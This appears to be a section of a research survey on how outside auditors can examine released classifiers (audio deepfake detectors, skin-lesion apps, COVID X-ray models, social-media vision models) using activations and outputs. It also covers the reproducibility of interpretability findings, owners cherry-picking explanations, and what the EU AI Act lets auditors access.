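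The researcher reached opposite answers for AASIST and SSL-AASIST about what caused the failures on ASVspoof 5 and which branch matters. To measure each branch's effect, the researcher replaced its activations with those from a clip of the other class, then subtracted the effect of random activations with the same mean and spread. In AASIST, the effects were nearly equal, at 0.312 for frequency and 0.306 for time. In SSL-AASIST, they were 0.008 for frequency and 0.250 for time. Before the subtraction, the time branch's effect in SSL-AASIST was 0.895, of which random activations accounted for 0.645.

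The third reversal could be measured without a probe or a patch because the output layer is linear, so the contributions of different parts of the embedding to the gap between the classes add up exactly. A block of 32 activations called the master node contributed 5.92 of AASIST's total gap of 20.46, or 29%, but only 1.27 of SSL-AASIST's 18.60, or 7%. Someone who had studied only AASIST could easily have wrongly attributed the master node's importance to the design.

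One of the two questions that could not be repeated was which frequencies contain the evidence of a fake, since SSL-AASIST has no equivalent of the 23 nodes in AASIST that correspond to known frequency bands.

Two detectors are too few to estimate how often findings carry over, and several results for SSL-AASIST come from a single random seed. The developers also trained SSL-AASIST on artificially distorted recordings, so XLS-R may not explain every difference. But the detectors share much of their design and their labelled training data, so the reversals give an auditor good reason not to assume that a private classifier works like the most similar public one.

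#### Repeating the audit without the training corpus

Many of the steps used clips from the detectors' training data, which an outside auditor of a private detector would not have.

| Step | Clips used | Without the training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing confidence with activations on ordinary errors | ASVspoof 2019 | Possible only on the auditor's own labelled clips |
| Finding directions and patching branches | ASVspoof 2019 | Possible with other labelled clips, but the results may differ |
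| Checking that the embedding once separated the classes | ASVspoof 2019 | Not possible |
| Counting errors by class and checking confidence within a class | ASVspoof 5 | Possible |
| Probing the embedding on new speech | ASVspoof 5 | Possible |
| Moving the threshold and refitting the output layer | ASVspoof 5 | Possible, with some labelled clips held back for testing |

Without the training data, an auditor can still take the most useful steps for repairing the detectors, but cannot compare the results with those on familiar speech. The auditor could report from the probe's score of 0.859 on ASVspoof 5 that AASIST's embedding separates the new clips imperfectly. The auditor would also need the probe's score of 1.000 on ASVspoof 2019 to show that the embedding did better on familiar speech and that the new corpus exposed the weakness.

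### Skin-lesion classifiers taken from phone apps

An auditor can sometimes obtain the weights without the owner's help. DeGrave and colleagues extracted two of the five skin-lesion classifiers they studied, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, from the installation files of the Android apps. They rebuilt each network in their own software and compared it with the original on 1,000 images. One rebuilt network matched its original exactly, and the other had a correlation of 0.99 with its original.

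DeGrave and colleagues had less direct access to the other three. For ModelDerm, they used weights published in 2018, because the developers would not share the later version. DeepDerm was another group's reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the original data. For the fifth, the auditors trained a smaller copy of a competition winner, with three networks instead of the original 90. The findings about these last two may not fully apply to the originals.

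The audit worked as follows:

1. For each classifier, the researchers trained an image generator to alter a picture until the classifier's score reached a chosen level. The training also rewarded realistic pictures from which the generator could recover the original.
2. From each picture, the generator made one version that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant.
3. Two dermatologists discarded pictures with visible flaws.
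4. The same dermatologists compared the remaining pairs without knowing which version was which, and recorded every difference they saw.

The first step requires gradients, and therefore access to the weights, but nobody has to read or label activations. It also requires many images. The researchers used two public collections, one of photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying skin camera) and one of ordinary clinical photographs. They trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and collection. Training each generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics processor. The dermatologists then compared pairs made from 192 original pictures.

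The classifiers also responded to hair, brown spots and a pink tint in the skin around the lesions, and two of them responded to skin texture. The same feature could shift different classifiers' answers in opposite directions. In the clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin made a malignant answer more likely. This effect was strongest for the copy of the competition winner, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may have changed the skin tone or only the lighting, and the pictures don't show which.

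The researchers checked the pink tint separately, because software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images and recorded the scores. Pinker images received more benign scores from DeepDerm, whose output changed by up to 0.17, and more malignant scores from Scanoma. Both results matched what the dermatologists had seen. This is good evidence that the classifiers use the tint, and the check requires only black-box access. The evidence for most of the other features is weaker, because the researchers could not isolate them as well.

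The audit also explained individual mistakes. For example, Scanoma called a benign lesion melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

The work later passed peer review at *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, according to the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024). Stanford HAI notes that US regulators had not approved any image-based AI for dermatology, although consumers could already download both apps.

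Lists of features like these can leave a lot out. A later method called DREAM, described in a publication list from Stanford University, measures how much the identified features contribute when medical-image models predict patients' demographic attributes. The identified features explained about 42% of the models' performance in dermatology and 15% in radiology.

### Labelled neurons in a melanoma classifier

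Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) relied more on activations in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, where they searched a melanoma classifier for shortcuts neuron by neuron. They had trained the classifier themselves on the public ISIC 2019 collection, so this was not an outside audit. But they labelled its neurons with 2,533 test images, and an auditor could do the same with a reference set.

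For each of the 512 neurons in the last layer before the output, SemanticLens finds the 20 images that activate it most and crops them to the relevant part. A version of CLIP trained on skin lesions turns the crops into vectors, and their average represents the neuron. The auditor compares this average with vectors for phrases such as "blue-white veil" or "ruler visible". A person inspects the neurons that match none of the phrases, which may reveal a feature that was not on the list. A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron contributes to each answer.

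Some neurons matched signs that dermatologists use. Others matched red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales. The red-skin and plaster neurons contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", and the scale neuron contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

Dreyer and colleagues then removed 40 neurons with suspect labels. This slightly improved accuracy on clean images, but the classifier remained almost as sensitive to the artefacts. When they added a red tint to images without melanoma, accuracy still fell by more than 20%. The sensitivity fell greatly only after they removed images with artefacts from the training set, pasted artefacts at random onto the rest, and retrained the classifier.

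The artefacts therefore also affected the output through routes other than the labelled neurons. A red tint increased the number of false alarms, although it should have reduced them if red skin counted as evidence against melanoma. An auditor relying on the labels alone would therefore have predicted the wrong effect. A uniform tint may not resemble real red skin closely enough to excite the same neurons.

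The method did better on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose weights anyone can download. Some of the neurons that contributed to the answer "ox" responded to palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear in photographs of working oxen. The researchers generated pictures that contained these features but no ox. Any one feature alone had little effect, and the "ox" logit still separated real oxen from these pictures with an AUROC above 0.98. With all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

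The researchers found no important palm-tree neuron in another network, VGG-16. Adding palm trees to the generated pictures affected VGG-16 much less than ResNet-50, as expected from the labels. The activations suggested a shortcut that few auditors would have guessed, and tests of the outputs confirmed it.

### X-rays without lungs and speech without words

Auditors can also remove the part of the input that ought to matter. If a classifier still does well, it must be relying on something else.

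In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. As in many published systems, the positive and negative training images came from different sources. The classifiers did very well on new images from those sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps and generated images suggested that the classifiers relied partly on the letters that mark the left and right sides of an X-ray and on the position of the patient's shoulders. These explanations required gradients, but the drop in performance could be measured from the outputs.

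Haynes and colleagues later obtained similar evidence with a simpler test. Covering the lungs did not affect the performance of some COVID-19 classifiers. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites this work and a study of the Pitt corpus, a collection of recordings used to detect Alzheimer's disease. In that study, classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts alone.

In September 2026, Jouaiti and Ma tried this on five more collections of clinical speech. They used software to find the segments without speech, joined them and trained new classifiers on the combined audio. The table gives the weighted F1 scores they got with features from wav2vec 2.0, a general speech model. Weighted F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, averaged over the classes, and a perfect score is 1.

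| Collection and task | Speakers | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WoZ, depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| NeuroVoz, Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 |

The strongest result is for UCLASS, in which every speaker stutters. It shows that the silence in a recording can reveal where it was made. If a clinic records most of the patients and a university most of the healthy volunteers, a classifier could infer the diagnosis from the room.

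The evidence about the diagnoses is less consistent. In DAIC-WoZ, 76% of the speakers are not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66. A score of 0.74 is not much better, so we can conclude little from silence and speech doing equally well. For TORGO, the researchers tested on only three people, about a fifth of the speakers. An earlier study by another team had also found that classifiers trained on TORGO often learn the recording conditions. In both Parkinson's disease collections, silence did clearly worse than speech with these features, although it matched or beat speech in some tests with other features.

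A classifier trained on silence from TORGO still scored 0.92 after the researchers equalised the loudness of the recordings. Loudness had been an obvious possible explanation, since it depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. The researchers do not claim to have identified the source of the signal. The silence may also contain breathing or faint speech that the software missed, and these could be related to the illness.

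The study shows that these recordings contained a shortcut, but it doesn't show that any released classifier learned it. An auditor could test a released classifier by submitting the silent parts of recordings and checking whether it still separates patients from healthy people. This test requires only black-box access and a reference set.

### Classifiers inside Instagram and TikTok

The classifiers in Instagram and TikTok run on the user's phone, but they were much harder to reach than those in the skin apps. In *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024) modified Android to log what the apps did, then searched the logs for signs of a classifier, such as lists of numbers between 0 and 1. From these they traced the steps from an image to its scores. They chose not to copy the weights, which they regarded as the companies' intellectual property, so they had black-box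 access with scores.

TikTok's classifier estimated the age and gender of any face in front of the camera. West and colleagues displayed photographs from FairFace, a public collection labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, on a screen in a dark room. They pointed a phone at the screen for two weeks and collected results for 44,903 images. For children aged two or under, the median estimate was 13 years, TikTok's minimum age for an account. The estimates did not settle into the right range until the people pictured were about 40. The gender scores were least certain for Black people.

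The errors for young children are so large that they are probably real, but using a picture of a screen instead of a live face may have contributed to them. The researchers also did not find out what TikTok used the estimates for. If the company used them to check ages, many small children would pass.

Instagram's classifier gave every image 512 scores for things such as "beard" and "great wall of china". Researchers ran it inside the app on generated faces from eight groups, defined by ethnicity and sex. They had checked most of the faces by hand. The AUROC for eyeglasses ranged from 0.78 for Asian women to 0.94 for White men. For braided hair, it was 0.84 for White men and 0.15 for Indian women, so Indian women with braids usually got lower scores for braided hair than Indian women without them.

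The researchers looked for shortcuts by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey and checking which scores were still higher for one group than for the others. The score for "great wall of china" was highest for Asian women. Since no wall was visible, the classifier had presumably learned to associate the landmark with faces. Some of the other associations may be harmless. The score for "jewelry" was highest for Indian women, but the image generator may have given them more jewellery.

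The findings apply to particular versions of the apps. *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, a later column by the same team in Communications of the ACM, reports that Instagram has since introduced a model with more than 1,500 concepts. The team found no evidence that TikTok's estimates left the phone.

### Which findings needed activations

Outputs alone would have established most of the failures in these audits. Activations were necessary to trace AASIST's errors to its embedding and output layer, and they led researchers to the palm trees and carts. Researchers needed outputs to confirm both findings. Teams usually checked their own claims, and independent confirmation was rare.

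| Finding | What it came from | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| SSL-AASIST's threshold was in the wrong place | Scores and labelled clips | Repair worked on held-out clips |
| AASIST's embedding and output layer were both at fault | Activations, weights and labelled clips | Refitting the output layer removed some errors; no retraining |
| Skin classifiers respond to surrounding skin | Gradients, public images and physicians | Colour shifts by the same team, for the pink tint only |
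| COVID-19 classifiers rely on features outside the lungs | Gradients, and outputs on images from elsewhere | Another team's test with the lungs covered |
| A melanoma classifier has neurons for artefacts | Activations | Added artefacts changed the answers, but removing the neurons barely helped |
| An ImageNet classifier associates palm trees and carts with oxen | Activations | Generated pictures by the same team |
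| Silence in clinical recordings can predict labels | Data, through newly trained classifiers | Similar results from other teams on Pitt and TORGO |
| TikTok overestimates children's ages, and Instagram's scores differ by group | Outputs | None from another team in the published accounts |

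## Whether findings can be repeated and trusted when the owner has a stake

Independent teams have rarely repeated audits of released classifiers, so it is hard to know how often a second auditor would reach the same finding. In the most detailed test so far, which used a language model, analysts who made different but defensible choices would usually have described the model differently. Explanations of image classifiers also conflict. The problem is worse if the owner wants to pass the audit and can choose which of the conflicting explanations to present.

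### Thousands of analyses of one model

In August 2026, Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* examined GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The model's task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale searched for the circuit responsible, here a subset of the 32,491 connections between the model's components.

An analyst has to make seven choices to find such a circuit. Mahale took the options for each from published software, which gave 18,480 combinations, or specifications. One method of scoring connections crashed on this task, which left 15,840. No circuit met the required standard in 8,279 of those, and the remaining 7,561 produced a result.

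A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind that an owner might file with a European regulator. The statement places the behaviour mainly in the early, middle or late layers, and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate F is the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements. If n_c of the N specifications lead to statement c, then

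F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose ten auditors analyse a model. Six place a behaviour in the early layers, three in the late layers and one in the middle layers. Of the 45 possible pairs of auditors, 15 agree on the early layers and 3 on the late layers. The other 27 pairs disagree, so the flip rate (the share of pairs that disagree) is 60%.

Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding whether a statement is stable enough to file. The most common statement must account for at least 1 − α of the specifications, where α is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, at least eight of ten auditors must reach the same statement. The rule is fairly lenient, since if two of the ten dissent, more than a third of the pairs of auditors still disagree.

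GPT-2 small failed by a wide margin, with a flip rate of 73.2%. The most common statement, which described a distributed circuit in the early layers, accounted for only 41.1% of the results. The second most common, at 28.5%, described a sparse circuit in the late layers.

The table shows how far the flip rate would fall if all analysts made one of the seven choices in the same way.

| Choice made the same way | Options | Flip rate |
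|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.2% |
| How to measure whether the circuit does the task | 4 | 59.4% |
| What to put in place of a removed activation | 7 | 70.1% |
| How to score each connection's importance | 6 | 70.2% |
| How well the circuit must do the task | 3 | 70.7% |
| Which altered sentences to use for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| How to word the sentences | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which sentences to sample | 5 | 73.1% |

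No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement. The choice of how to measure success has the most influence, but it explains only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size, so a standards body that looked only at circuit size would probably standardise a different choice.

Under the strictest controls, which removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate was 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold Mahale had set in advance. This average combines large and small circuits, which gave very different results. When the statement included size, circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always led to the same statement, probably because they involve nearly every component. Among smaller circuits of equal size, 34–58% of pairs led to different statements.

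However, the search does find something about the model. The discovered circuits were more stable than random circuits of equal size, which had a flip rate of 38.2% under the same strict controls. The discovered circuits also shared 14% of their connections on average, about 45 times as much as chance would produce at the median circuit size.

Mahale found that the circuits were not interchangeable, so their disagreement can't be dismissed as a harmless difference between equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale checked whether the circuits got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60% of sentences, but almost all of this agreement was what chance would produce given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

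Some of the circuits were poor explanations. A third had only ten connections, and circuits at the low end of the accuracy range got about half the sentences wrong. A careful auditor might reject these. But circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections disagreed at least as often as those with ten, so rejecting the smallest ones would not remove the disagreement.

The study covers one small model and one task, and the flip rate could be higher or lower elsewhere. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on another small language model, Pythia-160m, but has not yet run the experiment. The flip rate also gives every specification equal weight, whereas real analysts may favour a few popular settings and agree more often. One of the four measures of success rejected almost no circuits, so it supplied 52% of the results instead of a quarter.

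The study gives reason for caution about claims of how a medical classifier works internally. Mathematical work already suggests that there may be no single right account of this. A claim that the classifier uses ink should be easier to repeat, although the result still depends on the images and on how the auditor adds the ink.

### Disagreement about image classifiers

No one appears to have run a study like Mahale's on an image classifier, but several smaller experiments vary one or two of an auditor's choices. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and measured how much each network's heatmaps changed during the final stage of training. They used 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly before and after that stage, so corrected mistakes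 could not explain the changes.

The table gives the average overlap between the earlier and later heatmaps, measured as the area highlighted in both divided by the area highlighted in at least one.

| Heatmap method | InceptionV3 | DenseNet201 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.519 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.643 | 0.690 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable explanations under one method, and DenseNet201 under the other. All three networks had an AUROC above 0.99, so their performance did not show this difference. The gap between methods was widest for COVID-19, where InceptionV3's overlap was 0.72 with LayerCAM and 0.40 with Grad-CAM++.

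Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 where explanations matter, because its stability score hardly depends on which heatmap method is used. But each score compares a method's heatmaps only with earlier ones from the same method, so similar scores don't show that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ highlighted the same parts of the X-ray. The experiment also covers only two methods, both based on gradients, and ResNet50V2 was the least stable under both.

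Some disagreement is to be expected because the methods calculate different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of six methods in which the typical rank correlation was below 0.5, even between methods that people treat as interchangeable. It recommends four steps before an analyst reports a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
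2. Compare how they fill in the features they leave out, and which baseline (a reference input, such as a black image) they use.
3. Rerun each method with more computation to estimate its approximation error.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if these checks rule out the simpler explanations.

A single method can also produce different results when an auditor repeats it. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along a concept's direction would raise the class's logit. A score of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get 0.7 with one random set of comparison images and 0.5 with another. An auditor who got 0.7 for ink would report that it pushes the classifier towards melanoma, while one who got 0.5 would report no consistent effect.

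Using more comparison images makes the concept's direction more stable, but not necessarily the score. The score counts only whether each image's logit would rise or fall. If the logit barely responds to the concept, a tiny change in direction can turn a rise into a fall, or the reverse. Averaging the scores from several independent runs reduces the variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs. An auditor with few images has to decide whether to use them for more runs or larger ones.

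A repeatability test has to vary whatever would differ between auditors. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which separate training runs of sparse autoencoders produced substantially different lists of features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed a more stable version for vision models, which ties the features to the data before training starts. *Ablating Archetypes* disputes the claimed improvement. When all the runs share a starting point, similar results don't show that runs from different starting points would converge, and two auditors working separately would probably start from different points.

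#### Agreement without evidence

Two auditors can also agree because their method depends too little on the model. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on classifiers that detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. They compared heatmaps from two separately trained copies of the same network. They also replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, to see whether the heatmaps changed.

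A method called XRAI produced the most repeatable heatmaps. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between heatmaps from the two copies was 0.64 for collapsed lungs and 0.84 for pneumonia. But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both datasets, because its heatmaps from a network with random weights still resembled the originals more than heatmaps of two different X-rays normally resemble each other. Some of XRAI's consistency may therefore come from the X-ray and not from anything the network learned.

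All eight methods failed at least one of the tests. For pneumonia, seven of them located the disease less accurately than a single fixed map made by averaging the marked regions in the training and validation images. Low similarity between the two copies is less worrying, because separately trained networks may really use different features. An outside auditor has only one set of weights to explain. The randomisation test is more useful to that auditor, and it needs neither the training data nor a second trained network.

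Even a method that passes this test can mislead. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets, but *CASE* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM often highlights the same region for different classes. If a heatmap for "melanoma" highlights ink, the auditor should therefore make another heatmap of the same image for a different class. If the two look the same, the highlighting is not evidence that the ink supports a melanoma classification in particular.

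### Guidelines for interpretability audits

Peer review does not always resolve disagreements about how a network works. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) opens with two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network carries out the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly.

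Lan and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is a public platform for continuous review, where researchers can post replications, criticisms and negative results that would not make a full paper. The second is a set of guidelines that researchers develop from those discussions and revise as methods change. The third is software that traces each claim back to its assumptions and evidence, and warns anyone who follows the claim if an assumption turns out to be false.

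Their examples of guidelines include:

- After a successful probe, intervene on the model to check whether it uses the information.
- Repeat activation patching with several kinds of altered input, and report how much the result changes.
- Run the method on a random model and check that the result gets worse.
- Test random or complete sets of cases instead of selected examples, and report the failures.
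- If a sparse feature seems to represent a concept, check how often it fails to respond to examples of that concept.

Lan and colleagues say the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, since critics might object that it is too early to set standards for a field that changes so quickly. They add that meeting the guidelines should never count as proof that a study is right. They have not yet tested the platform or recruited its users, and they leave open who would govern and enforce the guidelines. Good practice alone may still leave a lot of disagreement, since Mahale's specifications used only published options.

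*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, an ICML 2026 paper, sets out eight requirements for such audits, based on what regulators need. Domain experts must define the safety properties. Technical auditors must then find and validate the relevant circuits, translate their explanation into the experts' terms, and estimate how much of the behaviour it accounts for. After any correction, they must check that it lasts and has no harmful side effects.

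According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't automatically find circuits in large models or faithfully translate explanations into experts' concepts with measured coverage. A dermatologist can do little with a statement that a behaviour lies in the late layers. A list of visible features is more useful, especially when it includes an estimate of how much of the classifier's performance those features explain, as in the DREAM method.

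An auditor can apply Mahale's filing rule to a simpler claim that doesn't require finding a circuit. For example, to test whether a classifier uses ink, the auditor could run every combination of two reference sets, three layers, two ways of computing the ink direction and two kinds of random control, for a total of 24 analyses. If 21 of them (87.5%) support the claim, it passes at a tolerance of 20% but not at 10%. The report should also describe the three exceptions. If they all used the same reference set, the finding may depend on the images in that set.

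The rule has a weakness when the person filing the claim has a stake in the result. Mahale would require the filer to cite a source for each option and publish the program that turns results into statements. But the filer could still leave out options that give unwelcome answers, or include many similar ones that agree. An independent auditor or a standards body should therefore choose the options.

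### When the owner wants to pass

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings in which people ask for explanations. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the same thing, as when developers look for faults in their own model. In an adversarial setting, the parties' interests conflict. For example, a bank that refuses a loan may prefer an explanation that the applicant can't use to challenge the decision.

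Bordt and colleagues give skin-cancer detection as an example of the cooperative setting, because the company wants to help the doctors who use its product. The setting can become adversarial when a third party audits the same classifier, because the company's interests conflict with the auditor's if it could lose sales or regulatory approval over a finding.

The central argument is that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, even for someone who can examine the model completely. Every explanation method makes assumptions, and different assumptions give different answers. In one example, four methods explained the same prediction by a model that used 12 facts about a person to predict income. One method gave a large role to the first fact, while another gave the largest role to the ninth. An owner can therefore choose a favourable explanation without falsifying anything.

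Mahale's results suggest that an owner who wanted to file the second most common statement about GPT-2 small could try specifications at random and expect to find it after three or four that produced a result. Elangovan and Ting make the same point about heatmaps, since a company could report InceptionV3's overlap of 0.777 and omit the 0.643. They want makers of medical AI to name the explanation method in their regulatory submissions and validate again if they change it. This would prevent a later switch, but it would not stop makers from choosing a favourable method at the start. Elangovan and Ting also propose that researchers report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, which would make selective reporting harder.

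Researchers have made explanations misleading without changing a model's ordinary outputs. An auditor therefore can't infer from a classifier's normal outputs that an explanation is accurate.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has raised similar concerns about official assessments. Its white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), is aimed partly at experts on the committees working out how to apply the EU's AI Act. The BSI considers explanation methods useful for research and for improving models, but questions whether they are secure and reliable enough for assessment procedures or consumer protection. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a news summary of the white paper, the difficulties include explanations that can be manipulated and methods that disagree with each other.

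#### Tools that the auditor runs

These criticisms mainly concern explanations calculated after a decision. Bordt and colleagues consider explanations of single decisions about people, based on tabular data and usually supplied by the organisation that built the system. They identify four things the organisation can use to influence the explanation, three of which an auditor who has the weights can control instead.

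| What shapes the explanation | Who controls it if the owner supplies the explanation | Who controls it if the auditor has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation method | Owner | Auditor |
| Settings of the method | Owner | Auditor |
| Reference data | Owner | Auditor |
| Classifier's boundary between classes | Owner | Owner |

The auditor should choose the methods and settings before seeing any results, and should not reveal them until the owner has handed over the weights. Otherwise the owner could adjust the classifier to do well on those tests. Methods can disagree even when the auditor runs them independently, so the auditor still has to report how much the finding changes with other reasonable settings.

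The owner trained the classifier and so still controls the fourth item. Altering activations, with matched random controls, is a useful check because another auditor can measure how the classifier's output changes. It is less clear how well this check would work if the owner had trained the classifier to give misleading results when its activations are altered.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that auditors need explanations. They argue that an examiner with limited access can check only whether an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions, while one with enough access to test the explanation properly could usually test the decisions directly, making the explanation redundant. This argument is strong when the auditor already suspects a specific cue, such as ink, but weaker when the auditor doesn't know what to test, because inspecting activations can turn up candidates, as it did with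 the palm trees and carts in pictures of oxen.

An auditor should check every internal finding against the classifier's outputs. For example, if adding ink doesn't change the outputs, the auditor should not report that the classifier relies on ink, however clear the neurons' labels are.

This confirmation protects the owner from false accusations, but it doesn't protect patients from faults the internal search misses. If a classifier relies on ink but its activations don't show it, the search produces no finding to confirm. The auditor should therefore also test the outputs for a list of known shortcuts, whether or not the activations point to them. Some of these tests should go through the system that patients or doctors use, because the owner could supply the auditor with a different model or return an answer that belongs to another image. The auditor can check for this by running the same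 images on the supplied weights and comparing the answers.

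## What the law and audit practice allow an outside auditor to see and rely on

European law makes little provision for an auditor who has a classifier's weights but not its training data. Under the EU's AI Act, official assessors get access to the training data first and to the trained model only as a last resort. Journalists, researchers and other auditors without an official role have no right to either under these provisions.

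### High-risk classifiers and current dates

The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, such as identifying people by their faces or screening job applicants. A classifier is also high-risk if it is a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. A skin-lesion classifier sold as a medical device will usually meet both conditions.

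In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed these duties, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the change removed machinery from the high-risk rules but kept medical devices in. The maker of a melanoma classifier therefore has until August 2028 to comply with the high-risk rules, although EU medical-device law already applies.

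Some classifiers may never have to comply. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A melanoma classifier launched in July 2028 and never redesigned could stay outside the rules for as long as it is on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

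### Who may see the data and the weights

Before some high-risk systems go on sale, a notified body has to assess them. This is an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products, and the owner chooses which one to use. By Cen and Alur's definitions it is an external auditor rather than a third-party one. Its powers are in the European Commission's text of *Annex VII*:

- Where relevant and necessary for its work, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate.
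- It can ask the owner for further evidence or tests. If the owner's tests don't satisfy it, it must run its own.
- It can get the trained model and its relevant parameters, which include the weights, but only if it needs them to assess compliance, has exhausted all other reasonable means and gives reasons for the request.

For medical devices, the notified body that checks the device under product law also does this assessment. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended its powers so that it can also carry out periodic audits and visit the premises where the owner develops and tests the system. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the owner has to retrain the classifier before applying again. An auditor working only from activations could hardly justify requiring this, because the requirement depends on a finding about the data.

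Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities take over. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*, they get full access to the documentation and datasets on similar terms. They can also demand the source code if they need it and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The article does not mention weights, which are not normally part of the source code. But an older law, Regulation 2019/1020, still lets the authorities buy a product anonymously and reverse-engineer it. An authority could try to extract the weights of a skin app from its installation file, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

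The European Commission's AI Office supervises a narrower group of systems, including those built into very large online platforms. It can order an owner to provide access to a system and explain it, and can appoint independent outside auditors. Instagram and TikTok are very large online platforms, so an appointed auditor might see far more of their classifiers than West and colleagues could from a modified phone. These powers cover only duties that the Act places on those classifiers, and the AI Office does not supervise medical devices.

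| Who | Training data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Full access where necessary | Model and relevant parameters, as a last resort |
| Market surveillance authority | Full access where necessary | Source code, as a last resort; can also reverse-engineer a product it has bought |
| AI Office and its auditors, for systems it supervises | Full access where necessary | Can order access to the system |
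| Company that turns another firm's system into a high-risk one | Documentation, but no stated right to the data | Targeted technical access, including for testing |
| Journalist, researcher or non-profit | No right under these provisions | No right under these provisions |

The company in the fourth row might buy a general image classifier and adapt it to detect melanoma. It then takes on the owner's legal duties, and the original supplier has to tell the company about known limitations and failure modes. The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

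### Trade secrets

Owners usually protect weights and training data as trade secrets. In the EU, information qualifies if it is secret, it is commercially valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (Söderlund, 2025, *High-risk AI transparency?*). The protection can last indefinitely.

Trade secrecy does not block an official request, because EU law allows disclosure to public authorities that need the information for their duties. Söderlund calls this arrangement qualified transparency, in which an expert body sees everything but must keep it confidential. Nobody outside that body can repeat the analysis, which is a drawback for audit evidence.

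Other auditors depend on a contract with the owner, on published weights or on reverse engineering. EU trade-secret law generally lets people take apart a product they lawfully acquired, but a licence can forbid it. An auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement should make sure it covers the weights and images and leaves the auditor free to publish the methods, the results and any limits on access.

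### Classifiers that their owners assess alone

For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, nobody outside the company assesses the classifier before it goes on sale. *Article 43* prescribes internal control, meaning the company does its own assessment, for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Makers of biometric classifiers can also choose internal control if they have fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise, they need an outside assessment by a notified body. Makers of some products can also avoid an outside check by applying standards, if the product law allows it.

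Under internal control, the owner checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. Söderlund argues that the Act's reliance on such assessments may limit how well qualified transparency works. An authority can still inspect the classifier later if it decides to.

The documentation is therefore important, and the European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. An auditor would find these items most useful:

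- the version of the system, how it relates to earlier versions, and the changes made over its lifetime
- the general logic of the system, its main design choices and its architecture
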